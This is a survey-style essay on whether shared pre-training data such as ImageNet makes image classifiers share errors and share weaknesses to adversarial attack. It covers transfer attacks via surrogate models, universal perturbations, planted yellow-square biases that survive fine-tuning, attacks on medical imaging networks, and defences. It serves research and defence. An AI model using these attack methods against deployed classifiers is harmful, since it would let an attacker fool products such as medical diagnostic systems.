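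Bommasani and colleagues found mixed evidence that sharing a pre-trained model makes classifiers fail the same people. They trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models started from random weights, some used CLIP's features with a new final layer, and some fine-tuned the whole of CLIP. The models trained from scratch failed the same people most often, although the researchers had expected the models built on CLIP to do so. Their tentative explanation is that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity dataset because they were trained only on it, whereas CLIP's much broader training protected the others from some of those quirks. Among the models built on CLIP, those that kept its features unchanged failed the same people more often than those that fine-tuned it, which fits the original hypothesis.

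Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can also hurt the organisations that adopt it, even if the shared algorithm is the most accurate option. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant remaining on its list.

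A common list disadvantages whichever firm chooses later, because that firm has to take the list's second choice. With its own ranking, it could often have taken that ranking's first choice. If the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own rankings, this loss outweighs the gain in accuracy. Once the algorithm is accurate enough, each firm does better by using it, whatever its rival does. Just past that point, both firms adopt it, although both would be better off if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range of accuracies always exists, provided that independent rankings help the later firm in this way and that a firm benefits when its rival chooses less well.

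A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three applicants and only one is any good, and that rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which small departures from the true order are likelier than large ones. Each firm's own ranking puts the good applicant first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

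| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.4% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45.8% | 43.6% |

The firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both switch, each ends up with 43.6% instead of 44.2%, and the good applicant is more likely to go unhired.

The loss is small here, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. The theorem also depends on the firms competing for the same people. It does not apply directly to two clinics that use the same skin classifier, because they do not take patients from each other, but their patients would still lose the benefit of a second opinion.

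## Does a shared training set make one attack work on many models?

The errors counted so far were accidental, but an attacker can cause errors on purpose by making an adversarial example. This is easiest with a copy of the target model, because the attacker can use its weights and the same arithmetic as training to calculate which small changes to the pixels would most increase the model's error.

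Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their models' weights secret, but an attacker can alter a picture to fool a substitute model, called a surrogate, such as a free ImageNet classifier. If the altered picture also fools the target model, the attack has transferred. This requires no access to the target and no trial pictures that might alert its operator. If sharing ImageNet makes models vulnerable to the same altered pictures, attackers already have a surrogate for every model built on it.

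### Attacking a model nobody can inspect

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first tests, in 2013, of whether attacks transfer between models. In those tests, attacks transferred even between networks trained on separate parts of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two models can therefore be vulnerable to the same attack even if they share no training images. But both parts came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show whether attacks transfer between models trained on data from different sources.

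Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They took 100 validation pictures that five networks all classified correctly, altered them to fool one network, and showed them to the other four. Those networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the altered pictures, depending on the pair of networks. Three of the five were ResNets of different depths, but attacks did not reliably transfer better between ResNets. ResNet-50 misclassified 83% of the pictures made to fool VGG-16, and 79% and 82% of those made to fool the other two ResNets.

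The changes were fairly large, with a typical pixel value moving by about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255. Pictures with typical changes of less than 2 fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly to others. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class were much harder to transfer. They almost never produced that class on another network unless the team designed the picture against several networks at once.

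Pictures made in this way fooled Clarifai, a commercial service. Liu and colleagues knew nothing about Clarifai's model or training data, and its list of classes was very different from ImageNet's. An attacker evidently doesn't need to know the target's training data, but that data may still have to be similar to what the attacker's own models were trained on, and Clarifai could have trained on ImageNet as well.

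*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured how often transfer attacks work on four commercial services. The study tried 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, with 200 pictures for each. With ResNets as surrogates, Google's service misclassified 23% of the pictures on average, Baidu's 19%, Amazon's 7% and Alibaba's 6%. These rates include any pictures that a service would have misclassified without an attack, so they may overstate the attacks' effect. The pictures also came from only ten classes, and Mao and colleagues advise against using the figures to rank the services.

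Some of the surrogates were pre-trained on all of ImageNet, while others learned only from pictures in the ten classes. Pre-training made the surrogates much more accurate but hardly affected the attacks. When the surrogate was pre-trained, the services misclassified 1.8 percentage points fewer pictures and gave the surrogate's own wrong answer about 2 points more often. If the services were vulnerable because they shared ImageNet with the attacker, training the surrogate on more of ImageNet should probably have made a bigger difference. But nobody outside the companies knows what the services were trained on, and even the surrogates without pre-training had learned from ImageNet pictures.

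### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers the explanation that most supports the suspicion about shared data. It argues that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see. A network learns any pattern that helps it predict, visible or not. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same patterns, so an alteration that disrupts a shared pattern will mislead them all.

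Their definitions use two classes, labeled y = +1 (say, dogs) and y = −1 (cats). A feature f is any number computed from a picture, shifted so that its average over all pictures is zero.

- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- f is robustly useful if the average of min y · f(x + δ) is still above zero, where the minimum is over every change δ that is small enough to be allowed.

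A feature is "non-robust" if it predicts the label on unaltered pictures but a small change to the pixels can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. The bird feeder that leads networks to predict "hummingbird" is not a non-robust feature, because a small change to the pixels cannot remove a feeder from a picture.

To show that hidden patterns exist and that networks can learn from them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

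1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose a wrong class for it, say "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly, so that an ordinary network answered "cat" although a person still saw a dog.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on the original test pictures, with no alterations and the correct labels.

One version of the experiment gave each picture a wrong class chosen at random, and the other used a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

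| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content would have wrongly labelled the test pictures of dogs "cat". To score 43.7%, the network must have learned to recognize something in the alterations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of cats.

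In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on how networks learn.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested the link between hidden patterns and transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures made for a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often, after normal training, by attacks made for the ResNet-50. The paper's explanation predicts this, but a trend across five designs could have other causes.

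Two published responses tested the hidden-pattern experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features, and trained a simple model that could use only features that survive small changes. On the random-label version of CIFAR-10, the model reached 23.5% accuracy, so visible features explain at least part of that result. On the fixed-rule version, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so visible features do not explain that version's more surprising result.

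*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with shared patterns. Nakkiran designed attacks that fooled the network they were made for 98.6% of the time, but fooled a new network with the same design and training pictures only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A network trained on the non-transferring pictures, labelled by a fixed rule, got 2.5% of the original test right. Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with some noise and some wrong labels in the training set. Tiny changes to the pictures could flip almost all of its answers, even though the task has no hidden pattern to exploit and a perfectly robust solution exists.

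Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to hidden patterns. They added that the attacks that failed to transfer were the same ones from which a new network learned nothing, which strengthens the evidence linking transfer to shared patterns. The reply is convincing about transfer, which matters here because a common weakness requires attacks that work on more than one model.

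Nakkiran's figures raise doubt about how much networks rely on hidden patterns when visible ones are available. In a repeat of the fixed-rule experiment with ordinary attacks, the new network gave the correct class for 23.7% of the test pictures, but for 40.4% it gave the wrong class that the rule prescribed, as it would if it had learned from the visible content. With a different limit on the size of the alterations, it gave the correct class slightly more often than the rule's class, 33.2% of the time compared with 27.3%.

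According to the hidden-pattern account, attacks transfer between models because of patterns in the data, but those patterns need not be specific to ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues trace them to the data distribution, the source from which a dataset is sampled, and expect networks trained on independent samples from it to learn similar patterns. Some patterns might come from how ImageNet's makers collected pictures, while others might come from how cameras and image compression record fur or grass and would therefore appear in nearly any large collection of photographs.

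### What happens when the data change

A test of whether an attack transfers between models can change the attacker's images, the surrogate's training data, or the target's training data. If the surrogate and target both learned from ImageNet, changing the attacker's images does little to test the effect of shared training data.

Several of these tests use universal perturbations. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that adding a single faint pattern to almost any photograph makes a network misclassify it with high probability, and that patterns made for one network work well on others.

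Universal perturbations can be made using sample pictures, but in *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) made them from a network's weights alone. Each perturbation changed between 31% and 56% of the answers of other ImageNet networks. Random noise accounts for some of this effect. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) found that noise with the same size limit changed about 24% of VGG-19's answers. The perturbations Mopuri and Garg made for the four other networks in their study changed 38% to 42% of VGG-19's answers.

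Mopuri and Garg then tested patterns made for three ImageNet networks on networks with the same designs but trained on Places-205, a dataset of scenes. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers the patterns altered.

| Network | Pattern made with ImageNet pictures | Pattern made without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 30.1 | 18.6 |
| VGG-16 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 24.5 | 6.1 |

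Patterns made with ImageNet pictures therefore lost much of their effect on networks trained on different data, even though the designs matched. This supports the idea that shared data helps attacks transfer. (The CaffeNet figures overstate the effect of the data, because the Places version was the slightly different AlexNet.)

The patterns made without pictures give less support to the idea that a shared training set makes one attack work on many models. They too came from ImageNet networks, but on two of the three designs they worked almost as well against networks trained on Places. If the changes in the table were all drops, as Mopuri and Garg's wording suggests, such a pattern still changed about 43% of VGG-16's answers on Places and 50% of GoogLeNet's. Networks trained on objects and on scenes seem to learn enough of the same basic features for one attack to work on both. The comparison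 also changed the test pictures and the list of classes, so it can't isolate the effect of the training data.

Naseer and colleagues reported that attacks developed on paintings, comics or medical scans could fool ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time. They trained a program to add misleading patterns to pictures from one of these collections, then applied it to ImageNet photographs. For the highest rates, however, the program was trained to fool a network that had learned from ImageNet. Only the program's training pictures came from elsewhere, so the result is compatible with a weakness that comes from ImageNet.

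A harder test replaced the surrogate with ChexNet, a network that reads chest X-rays. The table shows the share of answers that changed when each pixel value could move by at most 10.

| Target, trained on ImageNet | Plain noise | Attack developed on paintings | Attack developed on comics | Attack developed on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 23.6% | 47.1% | 48.5% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 31.5% | 33.7% | 22.0% |
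| DenseNet-121 | 17.1% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 20.5% |

The attacks beat noise, but the version developed entirely on X-rays did so by only about four points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. An ImageNet surrogate was far more effective. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as the attacker's pictures, the attack changed 85.9% of VGG-19's answers and 75.2% of DenseNet-121's. The X-ray surrogate, also used with paintings, changed only 66.5% and 44.5% of their answers, even with a looser limit of 16.

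This is the best evidence here that the surrogate's training data matters, but it compares two very different kinds of image, grey X-rays and colour photographs of objects. The two surrogates also differ in design and task. A surrogate trained on photographs from another source would probably give a result between the two. The X-ray network may itself have started from ImageNet weights, as medical networks often do.

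*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), a more recent study of CLIP models, reports that the choice of surrogate models affected an attack's success much more than the choice of pictures. Universal perturbations made with ImageNet pictures succeeded 69.2% of the time, averaged over eight test sets, compared with 65.4% for those made with MSCOCO, another collection of photographs. The same attacks also fool different CLIP models, which weren't trained on ImageNet's labels, so a shared ImageNet training set can't be necessary for transfer, although the web collections these models learned from may resemble one another.

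*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced small, conspicuous printed patches that anyone can place in a scene to make a classifier ignore everything else and report a class of the attacker's choice. In their 2021 paper on "TnT" attacks, Doan and colleagues looked for less noticeable patches that would pass as ordinary objects. They searched the outputs of an image-generating network and found patches that look like flowers, as *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes. These succeeded up to three times as often as an earlier type of patch on the same pictures. That comparison doesn't show whether the patches work because models share data. A flower patch that fools many classifiers could exploit a cue from ImageNet, or it could simply dominate the picture.

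### Explanations that need no shared dataset

Attacks might transfer between any two accurate classifiers, whatever they trained on. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a version of this for an idealised source of pictures. It assumes that a smooth function turns a list of random numbers into each picture, so that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture. When the list is long, almost every picture lies close to the boundary of its class, however a classifier draws the boundary.

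Suppose that two classifiers disagree on a share δ of pictures and that neither puts much more than half of all pictures into one class. In the simplest case, the share of pictures for which a single change of size η or less alters both classifiers' answers is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2) − 2δ

where L is the fastest rate at which the picture can change as the underlying numbers change. If η is 2L and the classifiers disagree on 5% of pictures, the formula gives 73%. If a picture depends on 400 underlying numbers and L is 1, a change of this size is about a tenth of the picture's typical size.

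The formula does not include the training sets, so two classifiers trained on entirely separate photographs would share these vulnerabilities as long as both were accurate on the same kind of picture. The guarantee is weaker for real ImageNet networks, falling from 73% to 53% or less, because pairs of the 66 networks compared earlier gave different answers on at least 15% of images on average.

The theorem also proves only that a shared change exists, and an attacker using a surrogate may find a different one. The proof covers every classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if small changes don't fool people, then smooth functions of many random numbers cannot describe natural pictures. People do seem to cope with the changes that fool networks, so the theorem may not apply well to real photographs.

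*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that how models are trained can matter more than the data they share. Wang, Zheng and colleagues object to the usual tests of transfer, which let each pixel value change by up to 16 out of 255. A change that large can spoil the picture for any model, so high success rates need not mean that models share a weakness. They therefore reduced the limit to 4 and used 500 pictures that every model under test classified correctly.

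Attacks made for a standard ResNet-50 were tried on three other standard ImageNet classifiers (one convolutional network and two transformers). The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on average.

| Attack | Pixel values may change by up to 16 | Pixel values may change by up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| Most transferable of seven attacks | 71.9% | 14.3% |

The simple attack always fooled the ResNet-50 itself, so its failure on the others was a failure to transfer. Many ImageNet networks of different designs err on largely the same ordinary photographs, but here models with the same dataset in common mostly resisted each other's small attacks. Shared mistakes and shared openings for attack seem to be partly separate problems. (A model fine-tuned from the surrogate's own weights is a different case, because it has much more in common with the surrogate than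 a dataset.)

Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each model was sensitive to and in which direction. The maps of standard classifiers had almost nothing in common. Those of four adversarially trained classifiers were somewhat similar despite the classifiers' different designs, and the sensitive pixels tended to lie on the objects. The simple attack transferred among these four 1.4% to 13.6% of the time. These rates are still low, but the attack fooled its target model only 14% to 42% of the time, so a fair share of the attacks that worked at all also worked on other models.

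Attacks rarely transferred between two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, that learned from the same dataset. The simple attack transferred 0.4% of the time from the standard network to the adversarially trained one and 5.6% of the time in the other direction. A shared design and dataset are therefore not enough to make small attacks transfer. But the study did not vary the training data, and attacks might transfer less often between adversarially trained networks that learned from different pictures.

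*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks made for adversarially trained models transfer better than those made for standard ones, in a test with 2,000 ImageNet pictures and the larger limit of 16. This slightly complicates the hidden-pattern account. Adversarial training discourages a network from using hidden patterns, so attacks on such networks have to alter features that are harder to disturb, many of them visible. Other models probably use the same visible features, so the attack could transfer without any hidden pattern.

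### Transfer to newer models

Attacks built using older convolutional networks can still work on transformers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, reports that a basic attack built using four convolutional networks at once succeeded 32% of the time on ViT, the original vision transformer, and 53% to 68% of the time on three later designs, PiT, Swin and Visformer. The same attack succeeded 94% of the time against one defence that cleans pictures before classification and 21% of the time against another defence of this kind.

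These rates are much higher than the 2.8% for the simple attack in the July 2026 study, but the tests differ in more than the age of the models. An attack on four surrogates at once has to exploit something they share, so it is more likely to work on a fifth model. Attackers can use several surrogates, so results for a single surrogate and a very faint change probably underestimate the risk. Results with larger changes may overestimate how much models have in common.

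Multimodal models, which combine a language model with an image-reading component, have been tested less. Wang and colleagues changed only the image-reading component of LLaVA-1.5, an open model. With pixel values changing by up to 4, attacks made for the ordinary CLIP component caused wrong answers at most 0.6% of the time with three adversarially trained replacements. Attacks made for one of the replacements worked on the others 6% to 12% of the time. All the versions used the same language model, so sharing it did not by itself make attacks transfer. None of these tests covers the large commercial multimodal models of 2026, and success rates against the cloud services of 2022 or an open model like LLaVA are a poor guide to success rates against them.

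## Do the weaknesses survive fine-tuning on new data?

A hospital that wants to detect eye disease may download a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on its own photographs of eyes. The hospital never uses ImageNet's pictures itself, but its product starts from weights learned from them. Whether the product inherits ImageNet's weaknesses depends largely on how much of the network the hospital changes during fine-tuning.

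### What fine-tuning changes

An ImageNet network's last layer has one output for each of the 1,000 classes, so a developer with different classes has to replace it. If the developer trains only the new last layer, the features that feed into it don't change. If the developer trains the whole network, every weight can change, though usually in small steps. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* that, on most datasets, the features of networks fine-tuned this way stayed closer to those of the original ImageNet network than to those of a network trained from scratch on the new pictures.

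Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a classifier with a single layer to explain why old habits can survive. Each new picture x, with label y (0 or 1), changes the weights w in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ turns the score w·x into a probability. Every change is a multiple of one of the new pictures. A pattern that overlaps with none of them (mathematically, one at right angles to them all) keeps exactly the influence it had before. Real networks are more complicated, but something similar can happen in them. A set of eye photographs contains no bird feeders, so training on it gives a network little reason to lose a feature that responds to feeders.

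### Misleading cues

Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and adapted it to other datasets that had no yellow squares. They then added the square to test pictures that the adapted networks had classified correctly, and counted how often the networks now got them wrong. The square caused more errors in these networks than in networks first trained on clean ImageNet pictures, especially when only the last layer had been replaced. The effect did not depend on how many dog pictures had carried the square.

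Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the planted bias by scattering yellow squares over the new training pictures regardless of class. This worked when the whole network was fine-tuned, but not when only the last layer was. In an appendix, they report that the planted bias affected other network designs less than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning, so their main results may overstate the problem for full fine-tuning.

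ImageNet networks can learn misleading cues without anyone planting them. They tend to label a picture "chain-link fence" if a chain-like pattern is laid over it, and "tennis ball" if a yellow disc is. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, which has neither class. Adding the fence pattern to the test pictures pushed this network's predictions towards one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but hardly affected a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The same happened with photographs of birds, flowers and food. A product can therefore inherit a misleading cue from ImageNet, although tests with artificial overlays don't measure how often the cue would cause errors in normal use.

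In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic. They pre-trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in portraits of celebrities, and three others on less gendered tasks such as spotting hats. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 portraits to detect one of 11 other attributes. The gendered start made the result more biased than the other starts did for only four of the 11, including earrings and bags under the eyes. The networks inherited more bias when the attribute correlated strongly with gender, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few new pictures. The starting point stopped mattering at around 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

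Small changes to the new data removed much of the bias. In one test, only 20% of the people with eye bags were women, and a fine-tuned network wrongly reported eye bags in men more often than in women, by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of performance. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and performance, measured by AUC, fell from 0.88 to 0.85. (AUC is the chance that the network scores a random picture with the attribute higher than a random picture without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Giving more weight to existing pictures of women also helped, but less. Both methods require the developer to know about the bias and have labels for it.

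Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to the frozen layers in some of the earlier experiments, but that can't be the whole explanation. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks on 10,000 portraits with equal numbers of young and old men and women, and the networks that had started out linking age to gender were still more sensitive to gender than the others. Both the original task and the new one were to tell young faces from old, so fine-tuning may have changed the networks' features less than a different task would have.

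New data can also offset ImageNet's geographic skew. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street. On Dollar Street's objects, the network pre-trained on ImageNet then scored 8.4%, and one pre-trained on the more varied GeoDE scored 13.1%. When 20% of the new pictures came from Dollar Street, the ImageNet network scored 21.7%. Using about 13 more pictures from Dollar Street therefore raised its score more than pre-training on GeoDE instead of ImageNet did, though all these scores are very low for a test that accepts any of five guesses, so their exact sizes mean little.

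Pre-training on ImageNet can even reduce a bias. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much networks rely on where things appear in an image. Fine-tuned networks inherited some of this bias from ImageNet, but they had slightly less of it than networks trained from scratch, which learned only from a smaller dataset with its own quirks.

### Weakness under attack

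Zhang and colleagues tested whether ImageNet pre-training also makes networks easier to attack. They trained a ResNet-18 in three ways on each of seven datasets, including one they made from shifted and noisy letters of the alphabet. They then attacked every network with full access to its weights. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Trained from scratch | ImageNet start, new last layer only | ImageNet start, whole network fine-tuned |
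|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 60.6% → 40.2% | 86.5% → 3.4% | 89.8% → 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.3% → 56.0% | 88.0% → 8.2% | 92.0% → 27.9% |
| Car models | 74.5% → 53.6% | 41.9% → 0.1% | 81.3% → 18.6% |
| Food | 74.5% → 28.2% | 58.6% → 0.7% | 78.9% → 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% → 57.3% | 78.5% → 0.0% | 95.5% → 1.3% |
| Letters | 100.0% → 99.9% | 59.6% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 2.9% |

Pre-training made the networks more accurate on most kinds of normal picture but much more vulnerable to the attack. On CIFAR-10 and the letters, full fine-tuning barely improved accuracy.

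The networks trained from scratch were also vulnerable. When the attack could change pixels four times as much, their accuracy fell to about 5% on pets and 1% on CIFAR-10. They were also not always more robust than the fine-tuned networks. Under a tougher set of attacks, the fine-tuned flower network kept 11.4% accuracy, while the one trained from scratch kept only 3.5%.

To test whether the weakness came from ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues made universal perturbations for the original ImageNet network and added them to the new pictures. These fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks also tended to lose more accuracy when the new pictures were less like ImageNet's, although this trend is based on only seven datasets. Larger networks lost somewhat less accuracy.

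Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, seem to contradict this. They found that fine-tuned networks withstood direct attacks better than networks trained from scratch, with accuracy under attack rising from 50.9% to 85.0% in one case. But they used a simple one-step attack and tiny pictures, and most of their tests transferred networks from one set of digits to another, so the old and new data were much more alike than ImageNet and the alphabet. When they compared two starting datasets, the one closer to the new data gave more protection against direct attacks.

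Fine-tuning also made the network easier to fool with attacks built on the network it had started from. In another test, such attacks left a fine-tuned network with 17.5% accuracy, while one trained from scratch stayed above 80%. This is the more relevant danger for a company that keeps its own weights secret but started from a public model.

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested an attack of this kind that needs only the public ImageNet network. It alters a picture so that one of the network's features has an extremely high value and the rest stay near zero. Across five datasets, the attack fooled the network on 86% to 96% of the pictures it had classified correctly when only the last layer was new, 14% (flowers) to 89% (dogs) when the whole network was fine-tuned, and 3% to 7% when the network was trained from scratch. The dog pictures all come from ImageNet, so fine-tuning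 had less to change. These figures probably overstate the danger of an attack that has to go unnoticed, because each pixel value could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Three kinds of medical image

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who cannot inspect or query the product and has to train a surrogate for the same medical task. In some tests, the surrogate started from the same ImageNet weights as the product. They used 88,702 photographs of the back of the eye, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue. For each set of images, they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, some from ImageNet weights and some from scratch. The attacks could change each pixel value by about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Randomly shuffling the same changes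 did almost no harm, so the damage came from their pattern.

The table gives the target's AUC. A value well below 0.5 means that the attack made the network wrong more often than guessing would.

| Target | Surrogate | Designs | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet start | No attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| From scratch | No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet start | ImageNet start | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
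| From scratch | From scratch | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet start | From scratch | Same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet start | ImageNet start | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| From scratch | From scratch | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet start | From scratch | Different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

In the eye and chest images, attacks transferred much better when the target and surrogate networks had both been pre-trained on ImageNet. The pre-trained eye network failed against attacks made with ImageNet-pre-trained surrogates, but it kept an AUC of 0.80 or more when the surrogates had been trained from scratch.

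Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons: networks of the same design began with identical weights, and all the pre-trained networks may have retained features from ImageNet. Identical weights can't explain why the result also held across different designs, so retained features probably matter too. This is some of the strongest evidence that ImageNet can make separate products vulnerable to the same attack. But the study didn't test networks pre-trained on another large set of photographs, which might have shared just as many weaknesses.

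On the lymph node images, by contrast, attacks transferred less well between pre-trained networks. Pre-training had not improved accuracy on those images. It had improved accuracy most on the eye images, where attacks also transferred best. This pattern fits the idea that a network inherits weaknesses along with useful features, but it rests on only three kinds of image.

The team also varied the attacker's training data, using networks trained from scratch. When the target and surrogate had the same design and learned from the same eye photographs, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. The AUC fell only to 0.56 when the surrogate learned from other patients in the same collection, and to 0.75 when it had half as many photographs from those patients. For lymph node images, the target's AUC under attack was 0.41 when the surrogate learned from the same images and 0.67 when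 it learned from different ones. When the designs differed, changing the data made a clear difference only for the eye photographs. Private training data therefore gives some protection, and data from another hospital might give more, since the target's and surrogate's data here came from one source.

Pre-training can cancel that protection when the private dataset is small. The team trained target networks on a tenth of the usual data (about 3,900 eye photographs) and attacked them using surrogates trained on a larger, separate set. The pre-trained eye network's score fell from 0.88 to 0.13 against a surrogate of the same design, and to 0.45 against a different one. The network trained from scratch stayed at about 0.60, but it had scored only 0.61 before the attack, so it had little performance to lose. On the lymph node images, the earlier reversal disappeared, and pre-trained networks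 now lost slightly more than the others.

### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to avoid pre-training, but this lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 for networks trained on about 39,000 eye photographs. Bortsova and colleagues recommend avoiding pre-training only where the loss of performance is small, and only alongside other defences. They also advise developers to consider unusual designs and private data, and to keep the details of both secret while publishing how they tested the system.

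Chin and colleagues try to keep the benefit of pre-training without the inherited weights. Their method, Renofeation, starts from random weights and trains the new network to classify the new pictures while roughly imitating the ImageNet network's features. To keep the imitation loose, it randomly drops some features during training and averages the weights from many training steps. Attacks built on the ImageNet network succeeded against a ResNet-18 trained this way 6.9% of the time on average, compared with 74.3% for one trained with the most accurate fine-tuning method in the study. On four of the five datasets, Renofeation's accuracy was higher than that method's or within about 1.6 points of it, but on dogs it was 78.1%, compared with 84.4%. Chin and colleagues did not test attacks built directly on the new network, and starting from random weights may not protect against those.

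The remedy in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* is meant for those direct attacks. It starts from an adversarially trained ImageNet network and adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

total loss = classification loss + λ × average of max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here f(x) is the list of features for picture x, x′ is a slightly altered copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages features that change sharply when the picture barely changes. On pets, accuracy under attack rose from 15.7% to 77.7%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by 3.3 points. On car models, accuracy under attack rose from 18.6% to 53.5%, but accuracy on normal pictures fell by 16 points. Most of the improvement came from starting with an adversarially trained model, which on its own gave 75.4% on pets and 45.5% on cars.

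Another approach is to detect attacks and reject the pictures. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, trained a small network for each pair of classes and removed many of its connections to make it unlike the public model. When the main network assigns a picture to a class, five of the small networks whose pair includes that class also classify it, and the system rejects the picture if any of them picks the other class. This caught over 90% of attacks on classifiers of faces and traffic signs and reduced accuracy by less than 10%. However, covering every pair among 83 faces requires 3,403 small networks.

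### Newer shared encoders

Many newer products return to the riskier method of leaving the inherited network frozen. They add a small part for each task to a general image encoder, which turns pictures into features. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 18 such encoders, all trained on ImageNet or, for the DINOv2 models, on a larger collection that includes it. The attack alters a picture so that its features move as far as possible from those of the original, without using any information about the task. One altered picture could disrupt classification, the outlining of objects and other tasks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports similar results for CLIP and other transformers, on tasks including captioning and depth estimation.

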